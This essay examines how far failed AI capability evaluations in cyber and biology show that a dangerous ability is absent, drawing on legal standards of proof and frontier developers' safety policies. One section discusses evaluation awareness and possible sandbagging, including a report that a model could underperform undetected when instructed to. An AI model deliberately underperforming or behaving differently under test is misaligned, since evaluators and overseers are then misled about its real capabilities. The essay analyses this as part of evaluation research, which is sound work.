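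No model has solved any of the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's cyber tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Even if those 15 were a random sample of fully protected targets, the upper bound on the share a model could break into would be about 18 per cent.

These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. Suppose the 60 failures come from ten runs each of six tasks, and the model always gets the same result on a given task. The evaluators then have only six independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can do rises from 4.9 to 39 per cent.

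### When the test demands the wrong thing

Running more trials cannot make up for a proxy that differs from the real task. If a model fails the proxy 299 times, evaluators can estimate its success rate on the proxy under the conditions they used. Another thousand failures would make that estimate more precise but would not make the proxy more like the real task.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a proxy task is informative only if success on it is necessary for success on the dangerous task. If the proxy requires something the dangerous task doesn't, a model might fail the proxy and still be able to do the dangerous task.

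GPT-6 Astra completed one ExploitBench task through a flaw other than the assigned one. Under ExploitGym's rule that a model must use the intended flaw, this would have counted as a failure. The rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but which flaw an attacker used matters little to someone whose software has been broken into.

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think evaluators who understand a threat as well as the attackers do might be able to justify a proxy for misuse by people. They see no clear way to justify one for a model acting on its own, because the model might succeed by a method no human would use.

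### Weak elicitation

Evaluators can also choose the right task but fail to get the model's best performance on it. Weak elicitation therefore gives us less reason to conclude from a failure that the capability is absent, though it isn't evidence that the capability is present.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of a test that underestimated a model's capability. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of one common type of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when it had several. GPT-4 Turbo is now obsolete, but a newer model's score can still depend heavily on the supporting software, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

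Readers of system cards often cannot tell how much effort went into elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on their chemical and biological tests against a reporting framework called STREAM. All the reports covered some items less well, including detailed lists of elicitation conditions. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the capability or because the developer didn't try hard enough to elicit it.

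Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. The calculation for 60 failures is consistent with this because it sets an upper bound on the success rate only with a particular prompt and set of tools. Further training or better tools might raise the rate. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it is missing from information the user supplies.

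They allow an exception for misuse, where evaluators only need to find what an attacker could get the model to do. Evaluators may manage this if they have advantages the attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. The developer must then keep the weights secure, because an attacker who stole them would have much the same advantages. Evaluators may outperform an amateur but not a state's intelligence service, so they should specify which attackers a negative finding covers.

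A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the evaluators' methods would not bring out the ability at all, and an independent 10 per cent chance that the real task can be done without the skills the proxy requires. Even with unlimited trials, the chance of detecting the ability would be no higher than

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

If the evaluator had started at 50 per cent, a failure could then bring the probability that the model has the ability no lower than about 22 per cent. At that point, improving the prompts or the proxy would be more useful than running the test again.

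### Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and submit the justifications to outside experts. Conclusions about a current model depend on the first three assumptions in the table. Forecasts about future models depend on all seven, with the first three applied to future threats and to early signs of danger.

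| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Complete threat models | Evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm |
| Valid proxies | A model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous task |
| Adequate elicitation | The evaluators' methods bring out the ability if it is there |
| Necessary precursors | Dangerous abilities do not appear without certain milder ones |
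| A large enough gap | Evaluators have time to notice the milder abilities before the dangerous ones appear |
| Complete tracking | Evaluators know about every change that could make the next model more capable |
| Accurate forecasts | Evaluators can correctly predict abilities from those changes and earlier results |

They argued in 2024 that developers could not justify many of these, and proposed that regulators should stop development if independent experts found the justifications inadequate. They said this rule would have stopped a great deal of development immediately. A government unwilling to go that far could still require the list, so that critics would at least know what to check.

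Recent cyber tests fit the assumption that milder abilities appear first. GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack but not Zero Energy, a harder test that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, later completed. Anyone watching the easier test therefore had a warning before a model completed the harder one.

But the warning came only one generation ahead. Someone who looked only at Zero Energy would have seen the success rate jump from zero to 100 per cent. A score that counts only complete attacks can hide steady progress through the earlier steps, so evaluators should also record how far the model got.

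The same results suggest that capabilities are hard to forecast. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. Early failure was also a poor guide to later performance on ARC-AGI-3, which does not test a dangerous capability. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test launched in March 2026. Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the standard software in September. Near-total failure by one generation of models is therefore weak evidence of what the next can do, even when it is good evidence about the models that failed.

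Developers have made some progress on the other assumptions. OpenAI gave SecureBio a "railfree" version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had no biological safeguards. This is one of the advantages over attackers that Barnett and Thiergart recommend giving evaluators. OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to see whether that version would produce new ideas for biological threats, a small step towards finding dangers that the company's threat models might miss.

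### The biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

Those tests gave conflicting results. OpenAI treated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, so the open question was how much closer it had come to Critical, the next level. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that its scores on OpenAI's internal tests for Critical rose slightly overall. He says that if those results are accurate, there has been very little progress since GPT-6 Astra.

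The model had improved at harmless science. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 9 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work on a computer, and a record score on another benchmark that includes interpreting real biological data. Companies choose flattering benchmarks for launch announcements, but the contrast with the internal biology scores still needs explaining. OpenAI and the outside evaluators reported the following findings.

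| Evaluator | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilities relevant to the High and Critical levels | Slightly worse for High, slightly better for Critical |
| Sequitur Research | Carrying out a simulated laboratory project | Large improvement |
| SecureBio | Virology troubleshooting | About 61%, up roughly 3 points |
| SecureBio | Other biological knowledge | Better on human pathogens, worse on molecular biology and specialised topics |
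| SecureBio | Evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | 69.8%, down from 72.8% |
| Two pandemic experts | Devising new biological threats | Weak |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the changes in biological capability as mixed, without a distinct jump. The model still did far better than the median human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests, so the lack of a distinct jump is relative to an already high level. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access, which left limited time to try different ways of drawing out an ability.

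Refusals can also distort the comparison. SecureBio's published knowledge scores leave out questions that the model refused to answer. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have treated unwillingness as inability, but leaving them out could inflate the score if the model refused the harder questions. With OpenAI's outside filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent of requests in the DNA-screening test, while previous models had refused all of them. A reader who saw only that the previous models failed might have mistaken this drop in refusals for a large gain in capability.

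Sequitur tested whether the model could carry out laboratory work in simulation, rather than what it knew. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check its own results, a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance from people. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped.

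GPT-6.2 Astra may have improved more at long projects than at answering difficult questions. That would explain the gains on Sequitur's test and on Terminal-Bench-Science, but not the slight fall on SecureBio's DNA-screening test, which also involves long tasks. The practical significance of Sequitur's result is also uncertain. OpenAI says there is not yet even an indicative threshold for how much help on this test would be concerning.

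The two experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge looking for ideas. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. If their prompts were realistic, this is reasonable evidence that a novice would get little from the model at that stage. It is much weaker evidence of what a specialist could get with detailed prompts, because the experts deliberately limited their elicitation.

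#### Did the model recognise the tests?

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). This awareness weakens a negative result only if it lowers the score. It may instead raise the score, just as students usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam. But models may also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when instructed to.

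The commentator Mowshowitz thinks something like this happened in the biological tests. His "best fit" to the data is that GPT-6.2 Astra detected that it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well, whether or not this was a conscious choice. He also sees possible signs of underperformance in its answers to SecureBio. Neither OpenAI nor SecureBio has reported this as a finding.

Mowshowitz's explanation fits the contrast between dangerous and harmless biology, but the cyber results make it less convincing. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts in OpenAI's test of recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also completed Zero Energy every time. If the model holds back on dangerous tests, it evidently held back little on these. He would need a reason why biology was different, such as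 stronger training against helping with biological weapons.

Tests also disagree when nobody suspects that the model is holding back. According to thezvi, Irregular's cyber tests showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, despite the large gain in OpenAI's browser test. The conflict in biology could also have an ordinary cause. So far, evaluation awareness is a reason to trust the low scores less, but not to believe that the model is dangerous.

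Evaluation awareness is a more direct problem for tests of propensity than for tests of capability, because a model that recognises a test can behave well without hiding any skill. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended its system card to warn that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

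### When a failure is good evidence

Laboratory scientists check that a test works by running a positive control, a sample in which the test ought to find something. Evaluators can do the same with a model or a person known to have the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy became more informative once the Astra models had completed it, because their success showed that the network could be broken into. ARC-AGI-3 had such a control from the start, since people had solved every puzzle environment. Irregular's 15 unsolved challenges have no successful model to serve as a control, so it is harder to tell whether the models lack the skill or needed more time or better tools.

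A positive control does not show that the evaluators brought out everything the failing model could do. To check this, a developer could give a separate team a version of the model without safeguards, more computing time, and permission to train the model on similar problems. If that team also failed, the case for absence would be stronger. If it succeeded, the developer would learn before an attacker did that the first test had understated the model's ability, as in the Naptime result. The finding would still need a date, because better tools released a year later could change what the same model can do.

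With those precautions, a failure can be good evidence for a limited claim. An evaluator might be able to say that "novices with this model succeed at this step less than 1 per cent of the time, using the tools available in November 2026". The attack has to really require that step, and there have to be enough trials to support the stated rate. The claim would be strongest for a model that does badly even on an easier version of the step, since small improvements in prompting would be less likely to make it succeed on the real one.

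Researchers could test Mowshowitz's explanation by giving the railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra pairs of biological tasks that need the same skills, one obviously harmless and the other apparently dangerous. They would need human experts to confirm that the tasks in each pair were equally difficult, and an earlier model for comparison. If GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on both kinds of task, Mowshowitz's explanation would be much less plausible. If it did much worse on the apparently dangerous tasks and the earlier model did not, that would suggest that something other than ability was lowering its scores.

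Further training could then help to find the cause of the gap. If a few examples of the dangerous-looking tasks were enough to close it, the model probably had the ability already. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that people have to supply the examples, so this approach cannot rule out an ability that humans don't have.

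## How strong the evidence must be and who must supply it

Even careful testing usually leaves some doubt about what a model can do. Someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable and which side loses if the evidence falls short. Courts settle both points before a trial begins. AI developers have been much less precise, partly because they use the same evidence to decide what to do about a model and what to say about it.

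### Four legal standards

Gordon and Walton's *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens* describes four standards of proof. The weakest, a scintilla of evidence, requires only some evidence for the claim. Civil courts usually require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the case for the claim is at least slightly stronger than the case against it. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which American courts apply before permanently ending a parent's rights over a child. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, the highest of the four.

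The same evidence can meet one standard of proof and fail another. A developer might say its tests show that a model more likely than not can help a novice grow a virus, while a critic says nobody has proved this beyond reasonable doubt. Both could be right, because their apparent disagreement about the model is only about which standard to apply.

### When all the evidence is circumstantial

Courts have also disagreed about whether a purely circumstantial case needs a special rule. Berger's *The Rule in Hodge's Case* (2005) traces the idea to an 1838 murder trial in Liverpool. The victim was walking home from market with money in her pocket. The accused knew her, and witnesses had seen him near the lane where she died shortly before the murder, but four other people had been in the lane at about the same time. Later that day someone saw him several miles away, burying what turned out to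 be roughly the sum she was thought to have carried. According to the report of the case, Crown Court's *Hodge's Case*, no single fact was enough to raise a presumption of guilt.

The jury acquitted after the judge, Baron Alderson, told them that the facts had to be consistent with guilt and also "inconsistent with any other rational conclusion". He warned that people tend to look for facts that fit a theory, sometimes distort them slightly, and forget that one fact inconsistent with guilt matters more than all the others.

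Berger defends the rule by arguing that circumstantial evidence gives jurors two chances to go wrong, first in deciding whether to believe the witness, as with direct evidence, and then in deciding what the testimony implies. Experiments by Schum and a colleague support Alderson's view of how people reason. Some participants who had to combine a lot of evidence treated contradictory testimony as worthless, or even as support for what they already believed.

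The Supreme Court rejected a special rule for circumstantial evidence in *Holland v. United States* (1954), a tax case in which prosecutors inferred hidden income from the growth of the defendants' wealth. The defendants wanted the judge to tell the jury that circumstantial evidence must exclude every reasonable explanation except guilt. The Court called this instruction "confusing and incorrect" when the judge has properly explained reasonable doubt. It reasoned that circumstantial evidence can point to the wrong result, but so can testimony. With either kind, jurors must weigh the chance that the evidence correctly points to guilt against the chance that it is inaccurate or ambiguous.

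In *United States v. Van Fossen* (1972), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit stated that circumstantial evidence can support a guilty verdict without excluding every reasonable hypothesis of innocence. In *United States v. Nelson* (1969), the Ninth Circuit refused to forbid juries to base one inference on another. AI evaluators could hardly use proxy tasks if they adopted that prohibition, because they nearly always need several inferences to get from a test score to a threat.

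England dropped Alderson's rule in 1973, but Canada still uses a version of it. In *R. v. Villaroman* (2016), a repair technician had found illegal images on a man's laptop. The laptop had no password, but its only user account was in the man's name and someone had used it almost every day. An appeal court overturned the conviction. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the conviction was reasonable despite gaps in the evidence, because the trial judge was entitled to find that the evidence as a whole excluded every reasonable inference other than guilt.

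Prosecutors have to rule out reasonable alternative explanations, but not every conjecture, however fanciful, according to *Circumstantial Evidence*, a Canadian legal text. CFJC Today's *Supreme Court says circumstantial evidence can be enough for child porn cases* quotes the judge in *Villaroman*, who wrote that a rival theory must be based on "logic and experience applied to the evidence or the absence of ...". He admitted that the line between a plausible theory and speculation is not always easy to draw. By his test, leaked answers would be a reasonable explanation for a high score on questions that had been online for a year, but speculation if the evaluators wrote the questions last week and kept them on a locked server.

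The American and Canadian approaches probably differ less than they seem to. In either country, a juror who finds a reasonable innocent explanation ought to have a reasonable doubt, and Alderson's instruction mainly makes jurors look for one. It seems worth having AI evaluators look for innocent explanations too. But if they had to rule out every rational alternative before calling a model dangerous, proxy tasks alone would rarely be enough in biology, since a model may know the theory and still be little help in the lab. The 2025 trial with novices showed that this is a realistic possibility.

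Alderson's rule would be just as hard to meet for a developer that wanted to declare its model safe. The model's low scores would have to be inconsistent with every rational explanation other than inability, including weak elicitation. Applying this rule to alarming results and a looser one to reassuring results biases the assessment toward finding the model safe.

### The standards in formal terms

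Gordon and Walton stated the four standards as exact conditions in Carneades, a computer model of argument. In Carneades, an argument has premises, a conclusion and possible exceptions. The argument is applicable if the audience, such as a judge, accepts the premises and none of the exceptions. The audience also gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1.

P is the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a claim, and C is the weight of the strongest applicable argument against it. The conditions also use three thresholds, α, β and γ, whose values Gordon and Walton leave to the rules of each kind of proceeding. The last column of the table uses the invented values P = 0.8, C = 0.3, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2.

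| Standard | Condition | Does the example meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument for the claim | Yes |
| Preponderance | P > C | Yes, since 0.8 > 0.3 |
| Clear and convincing | Preponderance, and also P > α and P − C > β | Yes, since 0.8 > 0.6 and 0.5 > 0.4 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing, and also C < γ | No, since 0.3 is not below 0.2 |

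The argument against the claim keeps it from meeting the highest standard, so a stronger argument in its favour would not help, even one with a weight of 1. Suppose the claim is that a model can give useful help at the lab bench, and the argument against it relies on the model's low scores for fixing faulty protocols. If evaluators showed that bad prompts had caused the low scores, an exception would apply and that argument would no longer count. With no other argument against it, the claim would then be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

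These conditions compare only the strongest argument on each side, which is a problem for anyone who relies on converging evidence. If three test results each supported the claim with a weight of 0.5, P would still be 0.5. The claim would meet the preponderance standard but not the next one, and a hundred more results of the same weight would not change that. Gordon and Walton do not add the weights because the arguments may not be independent.

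An evaluator can avoid this by using all three results as premises in a single argument, which the audience then weighs as a whole. The combined argument may deserve a weight of 0.8 if the tests would go wrong for different reasons, but it deserves little more than 0.5 if one leak could explain all three scores.

Gordon and Walton adopt some of the computer scientist Henry Prakken's principles for combining arguments. A combination can be weaker than its parts, as when two witnesses' statements match so exactly that a jury suspects collusion. Combined arguments no longer count separately, which prevents double counting, and a flawed argument cannot be part of a combination. But the formal model does not calculate the combined weight, and people still have to judge how independent the results are.

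Gordon and Walton treat a weight as the strength of an argument for a particular audience, not as a probability. They reject some writers' proposals to translate preponderance as a probability of 0.51, for example, and proof beyond reasonable doubt as something higher, such as 0.81. Their standards therefore help to explain why a case falls short, but a developer cannot use them to decide whether a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is too much.

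### Who loses when doubt remains

Gordon and Walton distinguish five burdens of proof. An outside evaluator who claims that a developer's model can help novices make a pathogen has the burden of claiming, which means she must allege facts that would justify stronger safeguards if true. The developer has the burden of questioning, because it concedes whatever it fails to dispute. If it does dispute the claim, the evaluator has the burden of production and must supply evidence. The burden of persuasion, which the law fixes at the start, determines who loses if the evidence still falls short at the end. Throughout the dispute, each side also has the tactical burden of judging whether it would lose if the argument stopped there. This is the only burden that properly moves back and forth between the two sides.

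Legal rules differ on who must prove an exception. In a Californian murder trial, the prosecution must disprove a claim of self-defence, whereas in a civil case, a defendant who relies on an exception must prove it. When a developer claims that test answers leaked into the training data, the civil rule seems fairer, because the developer can search that data and an outside evaluator usually can't.

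The most important choice is what happens by default. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) recounts that Wigmore called the burden of proof the risk of nonpersuasion, meaning the risk that the person you are trying to convince will do nothing because of doubt. Whoever suspects a danger bears that risk if a developer will release a model with ordinary safeguards unless someone proves it dangerous, but the developer bears it if it must add stronger safeguards unless it proves the model harmless. The same inconclusive evidence can therefore lead to release with ordinary safeguards under the first rule and to stronger safeguards under the second.

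### What the costs of error imply

There is a simple way to calculate how strong the evidence needs to be before a developer adds safeguards. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. A false alarm means adding safeguards that the model didn't need, at a cost F. A miss means leaving them out when the model did need them, at an additional cost M. If the developer adds the safeguards, its expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, its expected cost of error is p × M. Adding them is better when

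(1 − p) × F < p × M,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 1 per cent.

The same formula makes sense of the legal standards, even if one doubts that they should be treated as probabilities. If wrongly finding for the plaintiff is as bad as wrongly finding for the defendant, the threshold is 50 per cent, roughly the civil standard. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. AI safeguards usually call for a lower threshold than criminal convictions because missing a dangerous capability is usually worse than a false alarm.

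How strong the evidence must be depends on the safeguard as well as on the danger. Suppose a safeguard imposes a burden of 1 unit and is meant to prevent a harm of 100 units. If it would prevent all the harm, it is worth adding when the probability of that harm is above 1 per cent. If it would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. A safeguard that imposed a burden of 0.1 units and prevented half the harm would be worth adding above 0.2 per cent. A developer could therefore reasonably start monitoring a model on evidence far too weak to justify blocking its users' requests.

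The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A false alarm loses a company customers and slows its releases, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a pandemic. If the company would bear only 9 of the 99 units of harm from a miss, its own threshold would be 10 per cent. It would leave out safeguards at a probability of 5 per cent, when society would want them above 1 per cent. The company could make this choice even if it were honest about its evidence, so there is a good case for having someone outside the company set the ratio.

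The formula becomes less useful when the possible harm is enormous. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million, and doubts about elicitation alone will usually keep the probability above that. The developer would then have to add the safeguards to almost any suspected model, however reassuring its tests. Developers can partly address this by counting all the harm a false alarm does. Blocking biology questions may delay a vaccine, which can also lead to deaths, so the ratio may be smaller than it first appears. Developers can also run another test when the result could change their decision and the delay would do little harm.

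### Adding safeguards and asserting a fact

A developer may be acting sensibly if it adds safeguards when there is a 1 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous capability. If it announced at that probability that the model had the capability, it would be wrong 99 times out of 100. An announcement needs much stronger evidence because other people rely on it. A government might respond by moving money from one threat to another, and people who had heard several false announcements might ignore a true one.

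Something like clear and convincing evidence seems a reasonable standard for asserting that a model has a dangerous capability. A developer could then make the claim before ruling out every reasonable doubt, but not on the basis of one ambiguous score. A precautionary designation doesn't require a finding that the capability exists. Anthropic, for example, applied its protections for Claude Opus 4 without such a finding.

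A developer that says "the threshold has not been crossed" is also making a factual claim. An acquittal means only that the prosecution has not proved its case, not that the defendant is innocent, and Scottish courts long allowed a separate verdict of "not proven". Likewise, a developer that has failed to show that its model is dangerous may have little evidence that the model is harmless. Ideally, it would say "not crossed" only after meeting a high standard of evidence that the capability is absent, and "not established" otherwise.

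### What the policies and laws require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies, nine of which define capability thresholds. The table combines excerpts from that report with Anthropic's more recent policy changes. The threshold wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind dates from 2025.

| Policy or law | What the threshold refers to | Who judges | What the threshold wording leaves open |
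|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.3 | Capabilities such as help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic, with possible outside review | How strong an argument must be |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | For High in biology, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | OpenAI | How much help is "meaningful", and how sure the company must be |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path | Google DeepMind | How sure the company must be that the model has them |
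| EU Code of Practice | Measurable tiers of risk, including one the model has not reached | The provider, which gives its framework to the EU AI Office | What confidence is needed to place a model in a tier |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | The developer, which must publish its approach | Which thresholds and what standard of proof to use |

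None of these definitions includes a probability or a named standard of proof. Google DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks comes closest to the cost-based rule, because it refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. But a company could still be unsure whether its model adds that much expected harm, and the definition does not specify how to handle that doubt.

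Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company originally built its policy on "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company would introduce stronger safeguards. The case of Claude Opus 4 showed that an earlier version of the policy also, in effect, required these safeguards unless Anthropic could establish that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

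Anthropic found that burden increasingly hard to meet. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). To avoid depending on those assessments alone, it had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This promise separates the two standards well, because Anthropic must write the report even if it finds that the model has not crossed the threshold.

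Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month and now publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the design principle as flexibility and a "strong argument". He adds that outsiders have to trust Anthropic because it can change the contents at any time. A revision in April 2026 partly addresses this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request an external review of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Outside reviewers can judge whether an argument seems strong, but without a stated standard they might reasonably disagree.

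The two sets of public rules leave most of the standard to the developer. Companies can sign the EU Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers and always include at least one that the model has not reached, so that they don't run out of tiers as their models improve. The Code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, but doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

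Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, although what counts as a violation is unclear. This gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. A company could be caught breaking a promise to strengthen safeguards above a 1 per cent probability, but probably not a promise to strengthen them "as appropriate".

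The same assessment, from December 2025, found such wording in most of the twelve frameworks, often for major decisions such as pausing development. It was also unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining their risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Without a defined risk tolerance, outsiders cannot work out the ratio of costs that a company's decisions imply.

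### When one missing step is enough

In June 2026 a critic of these policies argued that defining a threshold as a completed result, such as a working novel biological weapon, favours the finding that a model has not crossed it. Developers can safely test only parts of the process of making such a weapon. A developer needs evidence covering nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but only has to point to one missing or uncertain part to conclude that it hasn't. The critic thought this bias could arise without bad faith, and gave Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 and novel weapons as an example.

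The arithmetic supports the complaint. Suppose a threshold requires a model to help with five independent steps. If an evaluator is 99 per cent sure that the model can help with each of the first four but has no evidence either way about the fifth, she might put that one at 50 per cent. The probability that it can help with all five is then about 48 per cent, so the claim fails even the civil standard although nobody has found evidence against it.

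Part of this imbalance is justified. If an attack needs five steps, and there is one that neither the model nor the attacker can do, the attack will fail. Baron Alderson made the same point about a single fact inconsistent with guilt, but an untested step is not inconsistent with the theory that the model is dangerous. The Canadian approach is a better guide, because under it gaps in the evidence do not automatically defeat a circumstantial case. A developer that relies on the fifth step to rule out the attack should have a reason to think the model would fail there, such as a trial in which novices failed. Otherwise the finding should be "not established".

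The critic's argument also applies much better to some thresholds than to others. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology is to complete the full cycle of making a threat "without human intervention" when connected to laboratory equipment. A model that couldn't do one of the steps would not meet that criterion. OpenAI's High level requires only meaningful help for novices, which a model could give at one difficult step without helping at the others.

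The imbalance is most harmful if a developer adds safeguards only after finding that its model has crossed the threshold. In the example, a 48 per cent probability is too low for a finding but far above the 1 per cent at which action is justified when a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm. Anthropic did add protections for Mythos 5, so the finding did not leave that model unprotected. The critic replies that such protections are at the company's discretion, since no prior commitment required them. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument, because the company could leave them out next time without breaking its policy.

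### Intermediate warning levels

The critic proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them. Each level would concern a bottleneck, meaning a step that currently holds attackers back. It would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task in an uplift trial or how often an expert has to correct the model. There might be separate levels for knowledge and for carrying out the work. The developer would commit in advance to the result that triggers each level and, once one is triggered, would have to justify not adding protections.

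The rules discussed above seem to allow this. SB 53 explicitly allows thresholds with several tiers, and the EU Code requires them. Some companies already have something similar. Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, includes a scenario in which small groups with low or moderate skills can "consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols". Carrying out these protocols is a bottleneck that researchers could test with harmless organisms.

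A measurable trigger still needs a standard of proof, as the trial of novices by Hong and colleagues shows. Suppose a developer's policy had set a warning level at novices growing cells at least 1.2 times as often with the models as without them. The ratio in the trial was 1.24, so the models would have triggered the warning. They would not have triggered it if the policy had also required a statistically significant result, and the outcome would have changed again if the policy had counted only participants who attended nearly every session. A developer that chose the standard after seeing the data could therefore get whichever outcome it wanted.

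Adding triggers increases false alarms. If a developer had 20 independent triggers, and each went off for 5 per cent of harmless models, about 64 per cent of harmless models would set off at least one. That would be hard to justify if every alarm led to strict restrictions on users, but more acceptable if the first alarm led only to further testing or closer monitoring. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biological thresholds, reaching a threshold may call for further assessments, stronger safeguards or both.

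A trigger can also measure the wrong step. If attackers already succeed at a step 90 per cent of the time, a model that raises this to 100 per cent increases their overall chance of success by only about a ninth. A model that raises the success rate at a step from 10 to 20 per cent doubles their overall chance. The gain is 10 percentage points in both cases, so a warning level based on percentage points would treat them alike. Developers would do better to use ratios, but they still need a threat model to identify which steps hold attackers back.

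Committing in advance also helps only if the commitment lasts. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the three months after the February rewrite, and published marked-up copies showing each change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. A warning level would be easy to weaken in the same way. A developer could make its levels harder to abandon by setting them before it trains a model and applying any later change only to the next model.

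The proposal does not determine how cautious the warning levels should be, but the cost-based rule can help. For each safeguard, a developer could estimate how probable danger must be for the safeguard to be worth adding, then set the warning level at a result that would normally raise the probability that far. The developer might start monitoring after a modest gain in one trial, but block requests only after a second trial had confirmed a large gain. Critics could then dispute the cost estimates or the link between the result and the probability, and the developer would have to say which of the two it had relied on.

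## Whether setting the argument out in full makes the verdict more reliable

A developer that adopted warning levels would still have to explain how its results showed whether a model had reached one. Some safety researchers want developers to do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The nuclear, railway and aviation industries already use safety cases. Writing out every step ought to expose the weak ones, as a Wigmore chart does, but a careful diagram can also make thin evidence look better than it is. Three outside reviews from 2026 offer some evidence about which effect is stronger.

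### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety engineers write these cases in a notation called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). The author starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. One kind of step, decomposition, splits a claim into parts. Another, substitution, replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test, such as "the model failed these tasks" in place of "the model is poor at finding software flaws". Each step needs a side-claim to justify it, for instance that the parts cover the whole claim or that the tasks resemble real conditions. The side-claim serves the same purpose as Toulmin's warrant.

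*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE to set out an inability argument about cyberattacks. The argument begins with the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to a test score. The table follows one line of the argument.

| Stage | Claim | Side-claim it needs | A doubt they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical national infrastructure | The developer has chosen the risk models that matter | Some methods of attack may be secret |
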